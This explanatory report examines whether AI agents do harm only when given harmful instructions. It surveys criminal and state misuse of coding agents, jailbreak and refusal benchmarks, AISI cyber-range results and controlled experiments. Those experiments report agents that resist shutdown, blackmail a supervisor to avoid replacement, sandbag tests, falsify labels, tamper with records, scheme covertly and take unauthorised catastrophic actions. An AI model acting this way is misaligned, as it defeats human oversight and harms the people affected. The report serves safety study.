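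The story assumes that the agent can draw on a large network of other agents and models, that rewriting a scaffold can lead to uncontrolled copying, and that nobody has already built a more powerful AI able to stop it. Copying software is much easier than improving it, so the early steps are more believable than the later ones. The many broken agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced are evidence against rapid improvement. Although the catastrophe starts with carelessness, its ending also relies on a version of Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, because the winning agent seeks computing power to raise its test score.

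In a second scenario, an intelligence agency has a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but does no planning of its own. Officials decide when it should act and when it should hide, and use it to infiltrate foreign governments until nobody else has any power. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, likewise had no agency and depended on people for its strategy.

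This scenario assumes that AI systems become extremely skilled well before they can plan independently, which is less plausible now that agents work unsupervised for days. It also requires people who can direct the system and want to seize power with it. Because the dangerous goal belongs to the users rather than the machine, the scenario supports the view that human instructions are the danger. Institutional failure might conceivably replace malice, but someone would still have to make the strategic decisions.

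### Skilled persistence without a goal

Critics of Newport can accept that nobody wanted harm and still call an agent misaligned. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) points out that the paperclip maximiser, too, was "only doing what it was told". It also suggests that models may develop something like real goals, because companies now train them to succeed at coding, hacking and games as well as to predict text, and this may teach them to pursue success by any route. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* warns that models will learn to cheat if training tasks reward cheating over honest solutions, in which case training would work like the invoice check.

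Newport warns against treating a model's written reasoning as proof of its motives. A model's stated reasons are sometimes unrelated to how it reached its answer, and models trained on science fiction are more likely to write about AI getting out of control. These are good reasons to distrust what an agent writes about itself, but they don't account for its actions. If the agent consistently finds another route to the same result when operators block the first, describing it as having a goal will predict its behaviour. One of Newport's readers defended talk of goals for the same reason.

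The distinction affects which defences work. A second attempt will often fix a random error, and a simple barrier may contain it, whereas an agent that keeps searching will probe the barrier for gaps. The persistence may even come from the scaffold. If the scaffold prompts the model for a bolder idea after every failure, the agent will keep trying, whatever the model is like.

*The Hot Mess of AI* has evidence for both sides. Its tests, on models from 2025, found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question. Averaging E attempts divided the variance by about E, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again. These findings support Newport's comparison with the game of telephone. However, the tests had clearly defined right answers. Where developers reward the wrong thing, *The Hot Mess of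 AI* predicts that this mistake will dominate as models become more capable, because they will pursue the flawed objective more reliably.

### The contrast with AlphaFold, Cicero and Tesla

Newport argues that erratic agents are a design choice, because other powerful AI systems don't inspire the same fear. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy; and Tesla's self-driving technology. He says no Tesla has ever decided to ignore traffic laws to pursue its own goals.

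The comparison is only partly fair because these systems differ from hacking agents both in how they plan, which Newport stresses, and in what they can do. AlphaFold returns a structure, Cicero makes moves and sends messages in a game, and a car's controls steer, accelerate and brake. None of them can run arbitrary commands on a computer. Their safety could therefore come from their narrow range of actions, and a system that plans differently but has a hacking agent's tools might be just as dangerous.

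Ordinary coding agents make a better comparison, because they use the same kind of model in the same kind of loop. Their record supports Newport's claim that tools, limits and supervision matter, but weakens the claim that language models are unfit to plan. A reader also objected that narrow systems can't do the work people want agents for. Newport's alternative for cybersecurity, a person talking to a model trained on hacking, would be safer but much slower.

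### Supervision, better measures and liability

If the problem is that nobody watches the agents, the obvious remedy is to have people watch them, but a large swarm would need many people. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants to outlaw large swarms. OpenAI recently set about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem, and watching them would take 1,000 people at ten agents each.

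A commenter at Understanding AI is more hopeful that people will learn when to check AI output. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing documents that a language model had written, and the profession learned to check them. Learning this way works when mistakes are visible and small enough for people to survive them. An article in TIME argues that competition works against this caution, since people will select against AI systems that are easy to turn off and come to depend on the rest.

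The invoice example suggests how much checking would be enough. Suppose that before each round of copying, inspectors find and delete a share d of the agents that falsely mark invoices as duplicates. These agents' effective score falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − d), so they keep gaining on the agents that ask a person until d reaches one third. Deleting half of them each round would make them die out. But if a later edit hid the false duplicates so well that inspectors caught only a tenth of these agents, their score would be 0.81 and they would spread again. Supervision removes the danger only if it keeps up with such changes, and otherwise it selects for agents whose harm inspectors miss.

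Harris recommends using purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, to decide which AI systems reproduce, so that they gain nothing by deceiving human judges. But the automatic check on the invoices was also objective, and it rewarded the wrong behaviour. The operator would also have to compare a sample of invoices with what suppliers were owed, and keep the check where agents couldn't edit it.

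Newport wants companies to stop running unsupervised agents with dangerous tools, and wants regulators to hold companies strictly liable for any damage their agents cause. A reader replied that companies have to test such agents because competitors, criminals and governments will use them anyway. That is a reason to test them behind strong barriers and with people watching, which would address much of Newport's complaint. Liability would give companies a reason to pay for those precautions, even though the agents have nothing to lose. It would work best against harms that a company can afford to compensate, which excludes a global catastrophe.

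## What has happened when people gave agents harmful instructions

Liability may make careless companies more careful, but it won't deter people who use agents to steal. Since 2025, companies that sell access to language models have published accounts of people doing this. In nearly all of these cases, a person chose the crime and an agent did most of the work.

### From one extortionist to routine use

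Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for it. There were at least 17 victims in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said such an operation might once have needed a team of skilled attackers. The criminal made the decision to extort money, but Claude helped set the amounts by analysing the stolen financial records. It then wrote the ransom notes, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

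Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets.

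The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm and testing defences, so its instructions described a legitimate job. Only the attackers knew the purpose was espionage. This complicates the claim that catastrophe requires a harmful instruction. Claude did serious harm under an instruction that was harmless in its wording, but the claim still holds if "harmful" refers to the purpose.

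By 2026, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations, agents ran or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one case, agents did nearly all the work for a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters, which broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also obtained login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

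Many of these criminals gave the agent only a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and often didn't understand the systems it was breaking into. The agent was stealing because they told it to, but their instructions determined little about how it did so.

Attackers also needed less skill. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, and some of the group's agents kept working while their owners were away. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate agents, rather than in technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk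 model* (2026) reports that about two thirds of those accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

Agents given harmful instructions did not always succeed. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, but all failed. Anthropic also found no hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. However, Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service.

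### ARTEX and the effect of scale

Attackers who want to avoid a provider's scrutiny can plug a different model into a ready-made scaffold such as ARTEX, which a developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX by August, and the FBI issued a warning on 13 November. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX also works with American models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and cheap, and the FBI saw no refusals when users described the work as security testing.

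The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies kept circulating. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people who stole about 8.2 million records in attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly using ARTEX. In another case, a China-aligned group tried to break into the systems of more than 2,250 customers of one backup service. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers that the group had compromised, about 7%.

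With agents, a 7% success rate may be enough to make attacks worthwhile, though it would once have been a reason to give up. Suppose a human team can attack 10 organisations a month and breaks into 20% of them, or two. If agents can attack 200 in the same month and succeed only 7% of the time, they break into 14. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar view of the real attacks. CISA found that these scaffolds use the same tactics and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets.

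In one campaign, between October and early November, Amazon observed attackers using ARTEX agents to steal credentials for AI services, then using those credentials to run agents that stole more. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The campaign resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted, but people organised it, so it is not evidence that agents seek resources for themselves.

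### Malware that rewrites itself

In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described PromptFlux, experimental malware that sent its own code to Google's model Gemini and requested a version that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise. One variant was meant to do this every hour. PromptFlux was still in development, and Google found no sign that it could break into a victim's computer. Google also described PromptSteal, a simpler program that Russian military hackers had already used against Ukraine. It obtained commands from a language model while it ran, but did not rewrite itself.

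By 2026 a more capable version of the idea was in use. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, which it links to the group Midnight Blizzard, that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection, then prepared it for use. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

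This is the same process as in the invoice example, where inspection favoured agents whose false duplicates the inspectors missed, except that here somebody wanted that result. Defenders also lose an old advantage, because responding to a new detection rule used to take attackers days or weeks of work, and an agent can now do it without being told.

These agents repeatedly rewrote the malware rather than themselves. The people running the operation kept control of the scaffold, and stepped in mainly to edit the files that told the agents how to work. The Chinese-speaking group went slightly further. Its agents saved target lists and results in a memory that later sessions used, and one of them built its own store of knowledge about software weaknesses. This is the shallowest level of self-modification. It made the agents better at the job people had given them, and nothing in Anthropic's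 account suggests that it changed the job.

### How often agents comply

Reports of misuse describe attackers who had some success, so they can't be used to measure how often a model refuses. Researchers measure that by testing models on a fixed list of harmful requests. The best-known test of this kind for agents is *AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues. It has 110 tasks in 11 categories of harm, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task takes several steps, and the agent has simulated tools that return realistic results without affecting anyone. An agent earns points for each part of a task it completes, so a high score requires ability as well as willingness. Its results on a parallel set of harmless tasks show whether an agent with a low score refused the harmful tasks or was unable to do them.

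With no attempt to bypass their safety training, GPT-4o scored 48.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a jailbreak, a general-purpose piece of text designed to overcome refusals, GPT-4o's score rose to 72.7% and Claude's to 68.7%. The jailbreak almost eliminated the difference between the cautious model and the compliant one, and the agents still carried out the tasks competently.

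Those models are now old, and newer ones refuse more often, at least in some areas. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be compared directly with AgentHarm's, because AgentHarm covers many kinds of harm and gives credit for completing a task.

A refusal rate above 90% sounds safer than it is. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, somebody who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time:

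1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

With GPT-5.6 Sol the figure would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because the model may refuse every version of the same request. The provider can also notice repeated attempts and close the account, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Much of the protection therefore comes from monitoring users over time, which works only if the model runs on the provider's computers.

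Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, don't have that protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the models' safety measures largely ineffective, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a request but often complied when the testers repeated it. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In 2025, AISI had found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and by 2026 the gap had shrunk.

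### What a model can do without its safeguards

It became clearer in December 2026 how much a compliant model can do with a one-line instruction. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results on AISI's hardest range, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI gave the network strong security controls and did not plant a way in.

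The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and gave them a single objective, which was to take administrative control of the research department's systems. Nobody helped them after that. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give the details:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
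|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time, though twelve successes don't prove that the model never fails. Models have also improved quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. In the new test, both Astra models carried out original security research and built or repaired their own tools when needed.

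The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A mistake in the set-up gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. One standard protection was off for technical reasons. No human defenders were watching, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid a good security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

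However, Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027, at which point an attacker would no longer need to get past a provider's safeguards.

One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This criterion is close to the question of whether a harmful instruction is enough to cause harm. Such an instruction is increasingly enough to break into a company, provided that the person has a capable model that will obey and nobody defending the company reacts in time.

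The evidence that people could use agents to cause a catastrophe is much weaker. The recorded attacks led to theft, extortion and espionage, and none came close to threatening humanity. Breaking into many networks could disrupt hospitals or electricity, but turning that into a lasting global disaster would take further steps that none of these attackers attempted. In the earlier arithmetic about rare malice, the chance of success per attacker has risen sharply for data theft, but hacking tests are little help in estimating how much it has risen for mass killing.

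### An attack that nobody admits ordering

Threat intelligence teams look for malicious users, so their reports can't show whether an agent needs a malicious user to do harm. Neither can the ChaosGPT video. Cases where the person's role is small or unclear are better evidence.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. It ran on OpenClaw, the same scaffold as the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and several follow-up posts.

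The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The operator also shared the file that described the agent's personality. The file told the agent to hold strong opinions, not to back down and to defend free speech, but it contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw's standard version of this file invites the agent to edit it over time, and the operator was not sure which lines the agent had added or changed.

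There are at least three explanations. The operator may have ordered the attack and lied about it, in which case this is ordinary misuse. Or the operator may have written the combative lines, and the agent applied them to a rejected contribution. A sensible reader might have expected those lines to produce rudeness, but probably not a researched attack on a named person. Finally, the agent may have written some of the lines itself. If so, it followed an instruction it had partly written, much like the invoice agent that told itself to leave no invoice unpaid.

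The operator's account is anonymous and self-serving, so it can't establish who wrote which line of the file. Dated copies saved before each edit would have shown this. Without them, even an honest operator may not know how much of an agent's behaviour came from a person.

If the operator told the truth, the case is a small counterexample to the idea that agents do harm only when asked. The harm was to one man's reputation, though, which is far from a catastrophe.

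### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

It is also unclear whether agents acted on their own on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion and called for the end of humanity, and many observers took this as a sign that agents were forming their own goals. The site had no reliable way to check that an agent had written a post, and the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents.

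In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were involved in them. An OpenClaw agent left alone wakes at regular intervals, so it posts at a fairly steady rhythm. A person who prompts it disrupts that rhythm. Li traced six of Moltbook's most famous episodes to the accounts that started them. None came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing that suggests a person was involved, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to judge.

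The timing of posts is good evidence against the most dramatic readings of Moltbook. It is less useful as a measure of autonomy, because it shows only when somebody intervened. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following a system prompt to sound rebellious, and one that posts irregularly may have an unusual schedule. Talk of destroying humanity is also weak evidence of what an agent would do, no matter who prompted it.

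### When an agent goes beyond its orders

One of AISI's own tests provides stronger evidence, because the testers knew what they had asked the agents to do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

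The testers had given the agents a hacking task, so unlike the paperclip maximiser, this is not a case of a harmless instruction leading to harm. The task explains why the agents attacked something, but not why they targeted people outside the test, which no one had approved. Someone who gives an agent a dangerous job may therefore get more harm than they asked for. Screening out malicious users would not have helped, since the testers were safety researchers.

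## Experiments that change the instruction and watch the agent

An incident happens under one set of instructions, so it can't show what the agent would have done under another. To find out, researchers run an agent many times in an invented scene. They change one instruction, keep the model, tools, scaffold and scene the same, and compare how often the agent does harm. Because the scaffold is fixed, none of these agents could rewrite its own prompt.

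### What a change of instruction can prove

Suppose an agent with a ruthless goal in its prompt does harm in 60% of runs, and researchers then delete the goal. If the rate drops to zero, the harm depended on the goal, at least in that scenario. If it drops only to 20%, the task, the model's training or error must account for the remaining harm. Researchers can also keep the goal and add a rule that forbids the harm, to test whether the rule reliably prevents it.

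Harm can also depend on an instruction that is harmless in itself. An agent might resist shutdown while writing a report but accept it once the report is done. The instruction to write the report would then have caused the resistance. This result would count against both the view that only harmful instructions lead to harm and the idea that the agent wants to survive for its own sake.

A clean record has limits. If an agent does no harm in n runs, its true rate p could still be as high as the value at which n clean runs would happen one time in twenty:

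(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

An agent that does no harm in 20 test runs could still do harm in about 14% of runs, and one that does no harm in 1,000 test runs could still do harm in 0.3%. At a million runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful runs a day.

### Apollo Research's strongly worded goal

The evaluation company Apollo Research published an early set of these tests in December 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes the basic design. A model received a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and an order to achieve it at all costs because nothing else mattered. It then learned that its developers wanted something different, and had a chance to act against them, for example by disabling a means of oversight. Five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misbehaved in at least some of the tests.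 *The Law of Stop* (2026) also cites a finding that deception continued in over 85% of follow-up questions.

When Apollo Research removed the strong wording from the instructions, misconduct became rarer but did not stop. In one test, a model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of a set of mathematics questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose in this test, even when the prompt gave it no goal. Apollo Research attributed this to a goal of being helpful that the model had acquired in training.

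### Blackmail with and without a motive

In June 2025, Anthropic reported a larger study in which 16 models from several developers controlled a fictional company's email. In the scenario Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic varied whether the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction and whether the agent faced replacement by another model. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when both of these possible motives were present. The models almost never blackmailed anyone when both were absent, but either motive alone led some models to do so. Explicit rules against endangering people or using employees' private lives as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate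 it.

Nobody in the scenario asked for blackmail, and the assigned goals were ordinary business ones, so this harm did not require a harmful instruction. The study's best evidence for self-preservation comes from the tests where the only pressure on the agent was a threat of replacement. But replacement would also have ended the agent's work, so an attempt to finish its task could also explain these results.

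Newer models do much better in the same scenes. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scene and a corporate espionage scene, 48 runs in all. Every model refused to take part in espionage. In the blackmail scene, the models either refused or ran out of space while writing a refusal.

Part of the improvement comes from training on such dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on the problem since the original study. Training on artificial scenes designed to tempt the model brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it may have taught the model to recognise such scenes more than to avoid the behaviour. In a later experiment, Anthropic achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Because these examples resemble the test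 less, they are more likely to help in unfamiliar situations.

Some models still misbehave in scenarios they have not seen before. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran each new scenario 20 times per model. In one, company records could expose a suspicious payment, and a fictional founder asked for them to be changed. DeepSeek V4 made such changes in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

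In another scene, managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment on a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and kept this secret in 11. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though they often interfered openly. No one had told the agents to protect the model, but the scene included earlier objections that they could act on.

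### An aim that no instruction supplied

In their best-controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues changed a single sentence. A model had to judge from a transcript whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused to help with surveillance or to take part in experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

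One version of the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt instead stated that the "compliant" label would have this effect, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%, although the transcripts and the correct answer were the same.

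A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, and many Claude models refused to give a label. Lynch and colleagues also tested the original definition with an explicit option to decline. Several Claude models still chose the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of answers.

Nobody instructed these models to protect other models' refusals, and the task required an accurate label. The aim came from training, so it fits this report's definition of an intrinsic goal. But Anthropic had deliberately trained the underlying values, and the harm was a false record. The experiment weakens the premise that an agent's goals are only the text people give it, but it doesn't show that training produces a wish for power. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts that touched on Claude's values, so the much lower rates for other companies' models (1.1% to 14.4%) don't prove that those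 models are more reliable.

Fortune (2026) reported a related study from the University of California, in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating a human instinct to protect others.

### Shutdown under different wordings

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and carried on. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did this in 88% to 95% of runs.

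An instruction from the user to allow the shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% only when Palisade wrote that the instruction took priority over all others. *The Law of Stop* notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, although a system prompt is supposed to outrank the user.

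Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 runs for each wording. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so even trying to save its work first counted as a failure.

| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown | 84% |
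| Shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it submits its answers | 100% |

Under the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. In a small independent replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with the clearer wording.

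Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Its clearest wording also told the model how to comply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of priority from that of knowing what to do. But in the last row of the table, the model accepted shutdown as soon as it had nothing left to finish, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive.

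A critic in the online discussion replied that this is an example of the instrumental argument, because shutdown would have prevented the model from finishing its task. Separate rules against every such subgoal would not work for long, because a capable agent would find others. Another participant accepted that the model resisted shutdown to finish its task, but saw no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Palisade's researchers likewise attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks. The two sides largely agree about the cause but disagree about what more capable models will do.

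### Stop requests in recorded work

Thorstad objected that Palisade had studied a single task and that most of the remaining problem lay with a single model. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) covered many more situations in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop at different points in 150 recordings of agents doing software work. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models and six wordings of the request, and gave each model a way to check that the request came from a trusted operator.

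The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The table gives the results for the set with the highest rate, including a version without the check and a version in which the models were supposed to ignore a fake request in a file or search result.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
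|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored almost every fake request to stop, so its refusals of real ones probably reflect distrust of unverified messages. Without the fake requests as a check, it would look like one of the worst models. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for anyone, including an impostor, so it would score well on a test that counts only failures to stop, even though this behavior is a security weakness.

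Distrust does not explain every refusal, since 60.8% of the failures on the recordings of real developers came after the model had verified the request. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. The models put the task first in about a quarter of failures on these recordings. Some read a warning about their budget as a reason to hurry. None of this behavior required a harmful instruction, and a clear, verified order to stop did not always prevent it.

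### Catastrophic choices in simulated roles

The harm in the shutdown tests was small, but in *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models roles in which they could cause a catastrophe. Two scenes involved war and two involved a biology laboratory. The tasks included resisting an invasion and winning international recognition. The agent chose from a fixed list of actions, only one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. After each choice, a second model described the results, which were mostly bad.

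Each model played each scene 100 times. Most models chose the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused in the war scenes. The agents had no instruction to choose it, but they had full authority to do so, and Xu and colleagues designed the scenes so that no harmless action could fully achieve the task. One of the war tasks was also hardly neutral, since the goal was to achieve dominance through war.

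Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4o that it needed a supervisor's permission, which the supervisor always refused. In 4,000 runs, 1,000 per scene, the agent took the catastrophic action 16 times (0.4%). It never asked for permission in 12 of these runs, and in the other 4 it went ahead after being refused. The rule was far more effective than the prohibitions in the blackmail study, but a 0.4% chance of an unauthorised nuclear strike would still be intolerable.

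### With and without a long-term goal

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions across 400 scenes with five older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every agent had an ordinary task that it could complete honestly. When the prompt contained nothing else, a monitoring program found agents covertly pursuing some other aim in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure, such as a threat of dismissal for failure, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

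Ruan and colleagues present the effect of the goal as a measure of what agents do voluntarily, but the large increase is better evidence of what agents do under a harmful instruction. In their example, the prompt tells an agent auditing a bank to secure lasting access for itself and make the bank dependent on it, which a sensible reader would recognize as dangerous.

The rate of scheming when the prompt supplies no goal matters more for the dispute, but it is probably too high. One reason is that Ruan and colleagues kept only scenes in which at least one model had already schemed. Their monitor also raised false alarms, which made up 17% of the runs it flagged in a comparison with human judgments. That share is probably larger when the prompt supplies no goal, because real cases should be rarer.

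The table lists the four kinds of instruction. The rates come from different scenarios and models, so only comparisons within one study show the effect of an instruction.

| Instruction | What researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Covert pursuit of an assigned goal in 74–81% of runs (Ruan and colleagues); tampering with records in 0 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the model (Lynch and colleagues) |
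| Neutral task that conflicts with a limit or with the agent's survival | Resistance to shutdown in 88–95% of runs for three models (Palisade); blackmail in up to 96% (Anthropic, 2025) |
| No goal beyond the immediate task, or task already finished | Covert conduct in 22–32% of runs, probably an overestimate (Ruan and colleagues); no resistance to shutdown after the task (Google DeepMind) |
| Explicit prohibition or order to stop | Less blackmail, but not none (Anthropic, 2025); resistance to shutdown in 0–72% of runs, depending on model and wording (Palisade); catastrophic action in about 0.4% (Xu and colleagues) |

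### The newest models

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's recent cards describe overall conduct, which is less useful here than a comparison of conduct under different instructions. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties.

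Progress has not been steady. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a summary of Anthropic's card, adds that the model sometimes got around safety measures to complete a task, and that Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Completing a task was also the motive in the shutdown tests. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than any model in the experiments above.

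### Contrived scenes and suspicious models

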